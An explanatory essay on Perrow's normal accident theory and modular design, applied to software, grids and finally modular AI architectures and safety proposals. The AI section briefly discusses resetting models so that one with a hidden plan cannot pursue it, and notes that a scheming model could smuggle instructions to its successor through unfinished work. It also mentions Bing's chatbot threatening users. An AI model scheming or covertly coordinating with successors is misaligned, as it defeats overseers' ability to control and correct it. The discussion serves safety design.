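# Charles Perrow's argument for modular design, and its use for AI systems

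## How Perrow came from inevitable accidents to modular design

Charles Perrow was an American sociologist of organizations and a professor at Yale University. He is best known for normal accident theory, which claims that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because of the way their parts fit together. He published the theory in book form in 1984. From the late 1990s he also proposed a remedy, which was to build such technologies from separate modules and break up large concentrations of hazardous material, people and corporate power. Perrow had nuclear plants, chemical works, power grids and software in mind. Writers on AI safety have since taken up the remedy for AI systems, but whether it suits those systems depends on exactly what Perrow claimed.

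### The normal accident

In 1979 Perrow took on a position paper about the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core had melted that March. Until then he had explained organizations mainly by who held power in them. He recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that he soon decided the accident needed a different explanation.

Perrow traced the accident to two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between parts, so a change in one quickly forces changes in others. A system with both properties can have a normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them, even though everyone tried to be safe.

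Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) gives fairly concrete tests for coupling. In a tightly coupled process, the work cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little spare material or staff. Any buffers must be designed in, whereas people can improvise them in a loosely coupled process. Complexity is a matter of degree, since even in the most complex system most interactions are "linear", meaning expected or at least visible.

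Complexity and tight coupling vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands what has happened, even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so another dean can stand in for an absent one. Perrow expected "normal accidents" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, chemical plants and military early-warning systems. By "normal" he meant that accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent, and he compared them to dying, which is normal even though each person does it only once.

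Three Mile Island is Perrow's standard example. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the command to close had been sent. All four failures happened within the first thirteen seconds, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's account. Coolant drained away for 140 minutes, and the operators, following their training, cut back the emergency water that would have replaced it. More than half the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow pointed out that three of the four failures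 had happened before, and that the staff would have easily handled any of them alone.

### A dilemma about authority

A plant of this kind needs both decentralized and centralized authority. Because it is interactively complex, small failures can combine in odd ways that only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of, and they need the freedom to set the manual aside. But because it is also tightly coupled, events move too fast for consultation, and only the people at the top have a view of the whole, so everyone below must carry out orders at once. Management cannot drill its staff in instant obedience and also count on them to disobey when their own diagnosis differs. Perrow returned to this problem repeatedly and reported that "we could not find a way to have both." He found that in practice risky organizations erred towards centralization, which designers and managers preferred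 anyway.

A rival school, high reliability theory, thought that some organizations did combine centralized and decentralized authority. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and described operations that combined the two and had very few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, replied that these systems are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limits and controls the hand-off of aircraft between sectors, and keeps enough distance between planes for a controller to correct a mistake. On this reading, air traffic control is safe because it is divided into sectors, and no organization has to reconcile the two kinds of authority. The reply seems right by Perrow's own definitions, and it suggests that the dilemma can be resolved only by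 changing the system, not the organization.

### From redesign to modules

In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow had already listed redesign as one of three options for technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely so that their interactions become more linear and their coupling looser. But he treated redesign as a massive and inefficient undertaking and said little about how to do it.

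Dulac and colleagues complained that the only engineering solution Perrow had considered was redundancy, or adding backups, which he rightly faulted for adding complexity. Their example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core. In their view, Perrow had overlooked that if complexity and tight coupling produce the accidents, as he argued, engineers can build systems with less of both.

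Perrow had said so twelve years earlier. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed splitting risky systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepting the inefficiency. He also wanted robust designs instead of elegant ones, safety features built in from the start instead of added later, people with an explicit role as sceptics, and rewards for reporting errors. His highest-ranked measure was to give outsiders a larger part in accident investigations, so that a network of independent organizations "keeps the risky system honest."

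Meanwhile, the Bhopal disaster had widened Perrow's theory. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in the Indian city killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow did not count this as a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. But he was struck by how rare such an outcome is. The US government later calculated that 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential had occurred in the United States in 20 years. None caused a disaster like Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a nearby population that had no warning. The size of a disaster therefore depends heavily on how much dangerous material is in one place and how many people live beside it.

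That thought became the centre of Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which urges governments to shrink the targets that storms, accidents and terrorists might hit. The book names three concentrations as the sources of vulnerability (pp. 6–7): energy, meaning explosive, toxic and flammable substances and the water behind dams; populations in risky places; and economic and political power, as in the electricity industry, food production and the market for operating systems. The three reinforce one another. Powerful firms win deregulation, and this allows larger stores of hazardous material, which tend to be where people are. According to Perrow, a single ninety-ton tank car of chlorine passing through a city could endanger up to seven million people. Carrying smaller loads and routing them around cities would reduce the harm whether the cause was a tornado, an industrial accident or a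 bomb. Stockton (2007), in a mostly admiring *Book Review*, observed that several of the book's recommendations are only loosely connected to the size of targets.

Perrow used the word "modularity" in the title of a 2008 article, *Complexity, Catastrophe, and Modularity*. The same year he circulated a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, in which he argued that faulty code is everywhere and has so far done limited damage, but that in combination with an integrated architecture it poses the biggest cyberterror threat to critical infrastructure (Perrow, 2008). The version he published in 2011 under the same title contains his clearest account of what a module is and does. In the 2012 essay, Perrow then connected all of this work. He credited the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon with having pointed out, years earlier, the contrast between vertical integration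 and "what we now call modularity", and he used that contrast to reinterpret his 1984 book.

### What a module is, and what it is not

In 2011, Perrow defined a module as a group of components that depend heavily on one another but are independent of other modules. An interface is the specified connection through which one module affects another. In integrated design, the opposite of modular design, engineers build the parts into one another and can test them only as a whole.

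Simon's own illustration was a parable about two watchmakers, which Langlois (2023) retells in *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules*. Each makes watches of about 1,000 pieces. Tempus assembles each watch as a single whole, so whenever he puts one down to answer a customer's telephone call, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies, so an interruption loses him only the one he is working on. Langlois also draws the idea as a grid showing which parts can affect which others. If each of seven parts can affect every other, there are 42 one-way links, and any of them could have an unexpected effect. If one part instead serves as a common interface, and the other six are grouped in three pairs that communicate with each other only through it, there are 18 links and the designers know where they are.

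Perrow claimed four main benefits for this arrangement:

- A failure in one module does not cascade through the rest of the system.
- Engineers can test each module alone, and then test its interfaces with the modules it interacts with.
- They can change or replace a module without redesigning the whole, provided the new one meets the interface requirements.
- An intruder who breaks into one module, such as an application, still has to get past a protected interface to reach the core of the system. For software Perrow thought this the most important benefit.

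Langlois cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that programmers should divide a program so that each module hides its inner workings from the others. Otherwise, the modules can remain as dependent on one another's inner workings as before, so dividing a system into pieces does not by itself bring the benefits of modularity.

Perrow often recommended modularity together with several related ideas that are easily confused with it, including decentralization. Decentralization spreads control, ownership or hazardous material over many independent units, whatever their internal design. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) argued in Fortune China that the authorities could have required the operators to disperse their reactors at a modest economic cost, which would have greatly reduced the threat from the earthquake and tsunami. Each reactor would still have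 been as complex and as tightly coupled. Conversely, a single company can design a thoroughly modular product, as IBM did with its System/360 computers in the 1960s. *Risky business*, Lewis Branscomb's review of Perrow's 2007 book, notes that Perrow wanted to disperse operations but put them under a stronger and more centralized regulator, a combination that Branscomb considered politically unachievable.

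Redundancy duplicates parts so that one can take over from another, but it does not by itself separate them. Perrow thought that backups added late often caused accidents, because the original designers had not considered how the backups might interact with other failures. In an appendix to *The Next Catastrophe*, he tentatively exempted heavily networked systems, where traffic can take many paths and the network can isolate a faulty unit almost at once.

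Diversity of suppliers is the hardest to distinguish from modularity, because both seem to solve the problem of dependence on one product. Suppose six rival operating systems shared the market equally. A flaw in one would expose about a sixth of all computers, rather than nearly all of them as in a monoculture. But if each of the six were an integrated design, an intruder who got into one application could still reach the core, so the damage on each affected machine would be no smaller. If every computer instead ran the same modular system, the flaw would be present on all of them, but the damage on each would be confined to one module.

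Compartmentalization gives each unit only the information and powers its task needs. It can support modular design, as it does in Parnas's advice to programmers, but it only restricts what people or programs know and may do, so their actions may still affect one another. Intelligence services routinely compartmentalize, yet Perrow's 1999 article describes secret organizations as especially vulnerable to complexity and the least likely to adopt his reforms.

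Perrow himself was not strict about these boundaries. The 2012 essay contrasts the giant textile mills of nineteenth-century New England with Philadelphia's many small firms, and loosely describes regional economic development as a matter of "modules". This weakens the case, because evidence that small firms innovate well and spread wealth does little to show whether a partition inside a reactor or a program will hold.

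### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these texts amount to an argument with five premises.

1. Parts will fail. The fault may lie in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the environment, and no amount of effort makes all of them perfect. This premise needs little defence.

2. Catastrophe comes when failures interact and spread, and concentration enlarges it. The evidence for the two halves differs. Three Mile Island illustrates the first half well, but it stopped short of catastrophe. Perrow put Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima down to bad management, which complexity and coupling aided and did not cause. The disasters that actually killed people or ruined large areas are therefore better evidence for the half about concentration.

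3. The boundaries between modules limit interaction and spread. Air traffic control supports this. A tanker accident in *Normal Accidents* marks its limit. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and oil seeped from the torn tank into the pump room, then past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where the vapour exploded. By design the cargo tank and the engine room had nothing to do with each other. They were merely close together. A boundary contains trouble along the paths its designers thought of, and Perrow's whole theory concerns the others.

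4. Engineers can specify interfaces and guard them. Perrow's claim here is comparative: a few known connections are easier to protect than a great many hidden ones. That is plausible, though it also concentrates the risk. In Langlois's seven-part example, a fault in the common interface can reach all six other parts. Specification is difficult too. Perrow's 2011 article concedes that users keep putting software to uses its designers did not foresee, and that nobody can anticipate all the programs it will have to work with.

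5. The cost is bearable. Perrow was not consistent on this. The 1999 article admits that decentralized units are inefficient, while the 2007 book maintains that deconcentrating the electricity industry would barely reduce its efficiency. The 2011 article grants that integrated design is in many cases cheaper and faster, since it needs no complicated interfaces and less duplication. It also suspects companies of liking integration because it can keep competitors' applications off their systems. Langlois adds that finding the right boundaries is expensive in itself. Carmakers tried in the 1990s to buy in whole modules from suppliers, and retreated to keep control of quality and of the knowledge needed to build a car. Much depends on who pays, because the manufacturer bears the cost of modular design and the public receives a large part of the benefit.

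If the premises hold, engineers should modularize what they can. Where they cannot, the decision depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Perrow's extreme example was existing nuclear power plants. He held that nobody could modularize or decentralize them, and that society should abandon them because of their catastrophic potential, a conclusion he dated to 1984. Abandonment requires both conditions, so a system that cannot be modularized may keep operating if it cannot do catastrophic harm.

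Dulac and colleagues find the verdict too pessimistic. They argue that hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accident, and that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Perrow is less absolute in his encyclopedia entry, where he allows that engineers may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. He attributes much of the danger to American utilities taking over a small naval reactor and enlarging it to an unsafe size for economies of scale. He wrote that Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving, but far less efficient.

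## Perrow's cases: Windows, the Internet and the power grid

Perrow applied his later argument mainly to three systems. He criticized Windows for its integrated design and presented the Internet and the older American power grid as better models. He usually had good evidence that a system was concentrated, but much less evidence of how faults spread through it.

### Windows

In the mid-2000s, 90 to 95% of the computers on the Internet ran Microsoft's Windows. Perrow argued that Microsoft had made Windows needlessly insecure for commercial reasons. The company built its web browser into the operating system instead of selling it as a plug-in that customers could leave out or replace with a rival's. Microsoft told a federal court that this was more efficient, but the court rejected the claim, and the plaintiffs showed that the company could have made the browser easy to remove. Perrow thought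 building features in this way hurt security because a flaw in one feature now affected everything that feature was built into.

In *Internet Fraud as a Market Failure*, Perrow worried most about the kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine. Windows left the kernel without a protective interface.

The evidence about Microsoft's motives is fairly strong. Perrow's 2008 draft quotes a 1997 internal memo, written for Bill Gates, in which a manager said customers had stuck with Windows "through all our mistakes" because switching would cost them so much. In 2003 seven security experts led by Daniel Geer published *CyberInsecurity*, the source of much of Perrow's case against the Windows monoculture. The trade association behind it, whose members included Microsoft's competitors, accused the company of adding complex code to keep buyers from leaving. But the 1997 memo is about how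 much other companies' programs depended on Windows. It shows that Microsoft valued lock-in, not that lock-in made the kernel easier to attack.

The evidence of harm is weaker. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, attacked Microsoft's database server. It disrupted more than 13,000 Bank of America cash machines and took most South Korean Internet users offline. It also knocked out a process computer for six hours at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was already shut down. The details Perrow gives suggest causes other than the tight integration he blamed for the spread. Slammer got into Davis-Besse because the company's business network had several Internet connections that bypassed the control-room firewall. It spread worldwide because so many organizations ran the same unpatched product. Microsoft's own network was infected six months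 after the company had issued the patch.

Perrow acknowledged this weakness in 2011, writing "I have argued, but cannot prove" that the problem lay in faulty and insecure software, much of it from Microsoft. Victims left about 80% of breaches unreported, and when they did report one, they rarely disclosed which software had been running. The kernel argument also had a problem. An expert told Perrow that an intruder with only an ordinary user's privileges can already steal or corrupt files, or use the machine to attack others. A protected kernel would limit the damage an intruder could do to the rest of the machine, but much of the crime that worried Perrow could be committed without access to the kernel.

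Perrow's other remedy was competition in a market split among half a dozen operating systems (*The Next Catastrophe*, p. 267). No virus could disable them all, a nuclear plant could keep three different ones in case one failed, and the makers would compete on security while keeping their products compatible. A column in Communications of the ACM gave reasons to doubt that this would work. If one maker removes a feature that another's product depends on, the combination fails and it is unclear who should fix it. Operating systems also lack the tight standards that let drivers change brands of tyre.

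Damir Rajnovic, an engineer at Cisco, also objected in correspondence with Perrow that rival vendors often use the same code, so their products can be less varied than they appear. Whenever someone found a hole in OpenSSL, a free package for encrypting Internet traffic, many vendors had to issue fixes. Perrow replied that shared code was a small problem compared with the integration of Windows. He was probably too quick to dismiss it. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL exposed websites and products from many different suppliers at once. Breaking up Microsoft would not have produced real variety quickly either. Some economists proposed splitting the Windows business into three companies, but all three would presumably have started with the same code.

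### Measuring how far a change spreads

Perrow's best quantitative evidence came from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who studied the structure of large programs. Their main measure, propagation cost, is the average share of a system's components that a change to one component can affect, either directly or through a chain of links. The share includes the changed component itself.

The table for a system of twelve components has 144 cells. Modules A, B and C each contain four components that can all affect one another.

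| Arrangement | Marked cells | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve components interlinked | 144 | 100% |
| Three closed modules of four | 48 | 33% |
| The same modules, plus a one-way link from A to B | 64 | 44% |
| Plus a one-way link from B to C | 96 | 67% |
| Plus a one-way link from C to A | 144 | 100% |

The first link adds 16 cells, because a change anywhere in A can now reach one component of B and, through it, the other three. On this measure, three stray links undo the whole benefit of the modules. However, propagation cost gives a carefully guarded interface the same weight as an open one, and Perrow's argument depends on the difference between them.

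Perrow reports that MacCormack's team compared open-source programs written by scattered volunteers with proprietary programs that did similar jobs, written by company teams working in one place. Changes spread less widely in the open-source programs, and a comparison of five matched pairs gave the same result. Apple's Macintosh system was more modular than the other proprietary systems the team examined, but considerably less modular than Linux, an open-source operating system. The Mozilla browser began as proprietary software and became more modular than Linux after a major redesign to reduce its complexity. The redesign supports Perrow's view that integration is a choice, since it shows that a single team can design a modular program when it sets out to.

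The studies do not show that integration made Windows insecure. MacCormack's team could not examine Windows because Microsoft kept its kernel code secret. The team also measured how far a programmer's change to the design spreads, not how far a failure or an intruder gets. Perrow acknowledged that the studies did not discuss attacks, but inferred that modular programs would contain attacks better. That is a reasonable guess, because an intruder who takes over one component can often use its links to reach others. But a fault can also spread in ways that a map of the code does not show, such as by using up memory or flooding a network.

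Perrow describes a hacking contest in March 2008 in which contestants broke into a Macintosh in two minutes and a Windows Vista machine in a day, but never broke into the machine running Linux. He would have predicted that Linux would do best. He would also have expected the Macintosh to outlast Windows, so that result counts against his argument, though a single contest is weak evidence.

### The Internet

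Perrow called the Internet "a remarkable, vast, decentralized, resilient system" and thought other critical infrastructure could copy it (p. 11). Computers break each message into packets, which can take many routes. Anyone can attach a new kind of network or device if it follows the protocols, the free public rules for exchanging data. Largely voluntary committees maintain those rules. The network can add thousands of computers without adding a layer of management.

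Perrow also reported physicists' finding that a very small number of hubs have millions of links, and that disabling them would crash the whole network. He was reassured by the volunteer groups that defended the hubs. But this dependence on a few hubs is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same chapter, that such networks avoid the dangers of concentration.

By 2011 Perrow had a more careful account, which explained why there had been no catastrophe even though one company supplied 90% of operating systems. He argued that everyone needs the same few standards at the top, such as the Internet protocols and the format of web pages, but that there is great variety below. Computers run on different networks, with different firewalls and antivirus programs. An attacker would need extraordinary resources to sabotage one particular plant, and would still have hit only one target. He also expected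 cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the Internet, to help by breaking the Windows monopoly.

Later outages test this account. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* treated the event as a sequel to the monoculture warning of 2003. CrowdStrike's software was so closely integrated with Windows, running partly inside its kernel, that an error in it brought down the whole computer. Concentration made the fault widespread, because one supplier had sent all the computers the same file; they did not infect one another. This was a common-mode failure, in which parts that seem independent fail simultaneously because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Customers' Macintosh and Linux machines kept running, so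 a mixture of operating systems would have helped in this case.

Perrow had described a similar, smaller failure from August 2007, when so many Windows users installed Microsoft's regular update at the same time that Skype, the Internet telephone service, went down for two days. The rush triggered a bug that had been dormant for four years.

The CrowdStrike failure also reveals a conflict in Perrow's argument. He expected modular design and open competition to go together, but a company that seals off the core of its system keeps out competitors as well as intruders. A Windows Vista feature called PatchGuard stopped other programs from altering the kernel. The antivirus company McAfee complained that PatchGuard disabled some of the best features of rival security products. Perrow cited the complaint as evidence against Microsoft, even though PatchGuard was the kind of protected boundary he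 had been asking for.

The next large failure came on 20 October 2025, when Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region. Amazon traced it to the automated system that maintains the Internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Two processes interfered with each other and left an address record empty, so programs could not find the database. Other Amazon services that relied on DynamoDB then failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers. The problem was mainly a shared dependency. Amazon runs its regions as largely separate units, and the boundaries between them kept most of the trouble in Virginia, which is much of what Perrow wanted. But so many companies depended on that one region that people around the world noticed the failure.

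Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. By its own account, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems automatically copied the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the program that handles customers' traffic. Integrating bot detection into that program made a minor fault serious on each machine, and automatic copying spread the fault across the network. Better separation would have let the program keep running without bot detection.

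The Internet's basic protocols kept working during all three outages, as Perrow would have expected. The problems were in the layer below, where he had counted on variety but a few companies now serve a great many customers. In 2007, Perrow had warned that a company like Google might one day offer a virtual computer over the Internet and dominate that market as Microsoft dominated operating systems.

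### The power grid

Perrow considered the power grid the most vulnerable system in American infrastructure, but he admired how it had worked before deregulation. More than 3,000 local utilities had gradually linked up into three large grids. Each utility mostly served its own area and used the lines to its neighbours to cover shortages. In his later terms, these areas were modules, because there was a lot of activity within each one and little between them.

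Congress began deregulating the electricity industry in 1992. Utilities merged, and by 2000 the ten largest investor-owned utilities held 54% of all investor-owned generating capacity, up from 36%. Traders sent power long distances over lines designed for occasional help between neighbouring utilities. Major outages rose from 41 in the first half of the 1990s to 58 in the second half, and the average number of customers affected per outage rose from 355,000 to 410,000.

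Those figures do not isolate the effect of concentration. Over the decade demand grew by 35% and capacity by only 18%, and Perrow admitted that no fancy theory is needed to explain large failures in such conditions. Deregulation also split generation and transmission into separate businesses, even as it concentrated the industry. Transmission companies could no longer require generators to supply enough reactive power, a form of current that keeps the voltage steady but earns the generator nothing. Perrow relied here on Eric Lerner of the American Institute of Physics, who concluded that the new rules had tightened the physical coupling of the grid while making control more diffuse. Dividing an industry in the wrong place can therefore make the physical system it runs less modular.

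The blackout of August 2003 had a similar mixture of causes. An engineer at the regional control centre went to lunch without switching a monitoring program back on. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without warning anyone and then failed again on the backup server. FirstEnergy's power lines were touching trees that the company had not trimmed. The final cascade took seven minutes and blacked out parts of eight states and Ontario. Perrow presented this as a normal accident, although the company had chosen to cut maintenance.

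Engineers have since tested more directly whether large grids are more dangerous. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and colleagues found that the sizes of blackouts in 22 years of American records follow a power law, so very large ones are far more common than they would be if components failed independently. They also simulated grids in which demand keeps growing and engineers keep upgrading the lines. In these simulations, larger grids do better up to a threshold. Beyond it, the growing risk of large blackouts outweighs the benefit of having fewer small ones. This only partly supports Perrow, because it implies that a grid can be too small as well as too big.

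Adding slack may not prevent large failures if operators then use it up. In their simulations, Carreras and colleagues tried three rules for deciding when to upgrade lines, and none did better than the others at preventing large blackouts. Each upgrade added slack, but the grid then served more demand, which pushed it back towards its limit. Making individual lines more reliable even raised the chance of a larger blackout. Operators of a modular system could likewise use up the slack between modules unless a regulator stopped them.

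Allan Mazur and Todd Metcalfe (2012) compared the three American grids and found no relation between size and reliability. This is only weak evidence against Perrow, because they had three cases and their data covered only 2007 to 2010. That period excludes the 2003 blackout, and a normal accident may happen only once in several decades.

Paul Hines and colleagues (2006) pointed out a more basic problem, which is that protective devices tend to cause cascades rather than control them. The devices disconnect equipment under stress, which saves the equipment but forces its load onto the remaining lines. A module in a power grid therefore needs enough generation of its own to survive being cut off. Texas, whose grid has few links to other grids, lacked this in February 2021, when many of its power plants failed in extreme cold and it could import little power. A review of Perrow's book in American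 Scientist (2008) made a related objection to his whole programme, that reducing the density of people and infrastructure moves the risk to other places or times instead of removing it.

### Air traffic control

The grid shows how hard it can be to separate the parts of a working system. In 2009, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complained in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow had treated redundancy as the only remedy, though they agreed with him about its defects. The space shuttle Challenger's rocket joints had a second rubber seal behind the first, and when the first failed in 1986, the second failed with it. The backup seal had also helped persuade managers that launching in cold weather was safe.

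Air traffic control relies on decoupling instead. Its designers split the airspace into sectors, separated the phases of flight, and reserved different parts of the airspace for different kinds of aircraft. Leveson and colleagues used this example to argue against the high reliability school, not against Perrow, and it supports his later proposal rather well.

The air traffic control example also avoids a problem with Perrow's early evidence. He conceded in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents. If so, explaining the accidents by the coupling would be circular. Anyone can examine air traffic control's sectors and its rules for handing over aircraft without knowing its accident record.

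Two failures in Perrow's 2008 draft show the limits of the sectors. In September 1991, the New York control centre lost contact with all its pilots. During a heat wave, the telephone company AT&T had tried to switch to its own generators, but a wrongly set relay caused the power equipment to fail. The backup batteries ran for six hours, and almost nobody noticed because the staff responsible were away at a class about a new alarm system. More than 400 flights were cancelled, but no aircraft crashed, since pilots could find other frequencies, wait or land elsewhere.

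In 2004 the communications system at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, shut down when a software timer ran out, because staff had missed a restart required every 30 days. The backup failed within a minute. The failure disrupted 800 flights, and at least five pairs of aircraft came close to colliding. Splitting up the airspace had limited how aircraft could affect one another, but the controllers in each centre still shared one communications system.

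## Proposals to build AI systems from separate modules

A 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong is the most direct application of Perrow's later work to AI, and You On AI Encyclopedia's *Modularity Principle* describes it that way. The post argues against putting every capability into one general model, because such a model inevitably holds a lot of knowledge that people can misuse. It proposes that developers instead build a less capable base and add small, specialized modules as tasks require them.

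### Small modules, assembled for a task

In the proposed system, a router sends each request to the right module, which the system loads for the task and removes afterwards. Operators can put delays and checkpoints between modules to look for signs of trouble. Testers can check each module against its own requirements instead of probing a whole model at once, and they can set the strictest requirements where an error would be most dangerous. This is close to the separate testing that Perrow wanted for software.

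The post also recommends resetting models regularly. The milder kind of reset clears the context, the text a model is working from. Microsoft did something similar when its Bing chatbot began to threaten users in long conversations. It limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day. The more drastic kind resets the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. After a model had worked on a project for a while, its operators would reset and partly retrain it, then give the unfinished work to the new version. The post argues that a model with a hidden plan needs time to make an offer, wait for the answer and respond, and that a reset would interrupt that process. It compares this to secret research, where each worker knows only part of the project.

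Clearing the context probably helped with Bing. The case for resetting the weights is weaker, because if training gave the first version a bad tendency, the same training will probably give it to the next one. The unfinished project is also an interface between the two versions, and a scheming model could leave instructions in it for its successor.

The post acknowledges that frequent retraining would be expensive and that modularity does not solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It recommends working on both modularity and alignment, so that even a module with one narrow job has some sense of ethics. Some of its technical evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers extracted the parts that recognize a single category of picture. These parts usually did their task as well as the original network, but performance sometimes dropped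 when the researchers combined many of them.

### Did Perrow propose just-in-time assembly?

The post credits *The Next Catastrophe* with the idea of "just in time assembly", in which parts come together only when they are needed. This is mostly a misreading. Perrow mentions just-in-time deliveries in his chapter on the chemical industry (p. 208), in a list of ways companies had cut their stocks of toxic material. Monsanto halved the volume of highly toxic gases it stored worldwide by having raw materials delivered just in time. DuPont had been keeping 40,000 to 50,000 pounds of MIC, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, and found a way to make and use it in a closed loop that held at most two pounds. Both changes left less poison to escape, so the examples concern the concentration of hazards rather than the way parts interact.

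The book tends toward the opposite view of manufacturing in general. Perrow approvingly quotes the writer Barry Lynn, who described a global production system "geared so tightly and leveraged so finely" that a breakdown anywhere spreads everywhere (p. 302). In September 1999 an earthquake in Taiwan interrupted the island's electricity and transport for a week. Stocks of key computer parts ran out in the United States, and thousands of assembly lines closed.

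Just-in-time supply tightens coupling in Perrow's sense, because it removes the spare stock that would let a factory keep working after a late delivery. Roberto (2007) made this connection when he applied Perrow's theory to lean global supply chains. An insurance company's supply-chain manager, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Japan Earthquake Shows Business Reengineering Relies on Bogus Thinking* (2011), likewise thought some of the savings from just-in-time deliveries were turning into weak links. Companies with more backup inventory coped better with one supply disruption, according to Tuck School of Business' *Operations' Intricate Science*.

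Whether just-in-time supply makes a system safer therefore depends on whether the stock is a buffer or a hazard. Spare computer chips are a buffer, while a tank of MIC is mainly a hazard. AI modules could be either. If a module contains knowledge about dangerous viruses, loading it only when necessary gives users less time to misuse it and other modules less time to interact with it in unplanned ways. But if a module checks the work of the others and the router fails to load it in time, the system must either stop or carry on unchecked. The post proposes both assembling modules on demand and adding delays between them, which is possible only for tasks that can wait.

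### Four things called modular AI

People use the phrase "modular AI" for at least four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Module | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Removable parts of one network | A group of the network's parameters | The numbers that pass between layers, and the router that chooses a part |
| Narrow services | A system built for one task | A request and a result |
| Teams of agents | An agent with its own task, information and permissions | Messages, shared files and tools |
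| Independent providers | A company and its models | A contract and a common technical standard |

These arrangements are largely independent of one another. For example, a company could carefully divide tasks among a team of agents that all use the same indivisible model.

### Removable parts of one network

Many large language models are "mixtures of experts". Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Experts in a standard model tend to specialize in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than subjects, so a single text uses most of them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject. A standard model's scores fell by about 10 percentage points, so its design was still integrated even though it was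 divided into experts.

They then trained a model of the same size, 14 billion parameters, in which all the tokens of a document had to share one pool of experts. Keeping only a quarter of the experts now lowered performance by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The complete model did slightly worse than the standard one on most tests, scoring 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems, for example. Like the redesign of the Mozilla browser, this suggests that designers can partly choose how integrated a system is.

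Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained the experts separately in *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and meant to let organizations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each expert learns from its owner's data alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the developers can combine the experts without training them together. Adding seven experts raised the average benchmark score from 42.4 to 52.4. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed.

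This depends heavily on the shared public model. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without the training alongside the frozen copy. The best modular version also performed worse than a conventional mixture of experts trained jointly on all the same data, with about twice the computation, scoring 47.8 against 51.5.

Other teams have used removable parts to control dangerous knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that text labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of parameters, then set those parameters to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model whose knowledge of biology was suppressed after training, by an ordinary "unlearning"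 method, needed only 13 million. Removing the part therefore worked about as well as leaving the subject out of training. The method slowed training by 6%, and it was tested here on a model with only 254 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable parts. The provider can switch on different parts for different customers, so one model does roughly the work of five separately trained models.

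Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started with models that were already trained. They added eight experts to each layer, let training on hazardous text change only those experts, and trained the router to send such text to them. Then they deleted the new experts. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% with the new experts and 32.4% without them. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

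However, in another model, Intern-S2, a large part of the hazardous knowledge was outside the new experts, in parts of the network that the model also uses for other things. Deleting the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of experts at random left the score at about 79%, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. The team lowered the score to 29.6% by deleting the new experts and also altering parameters that stay in the released model.

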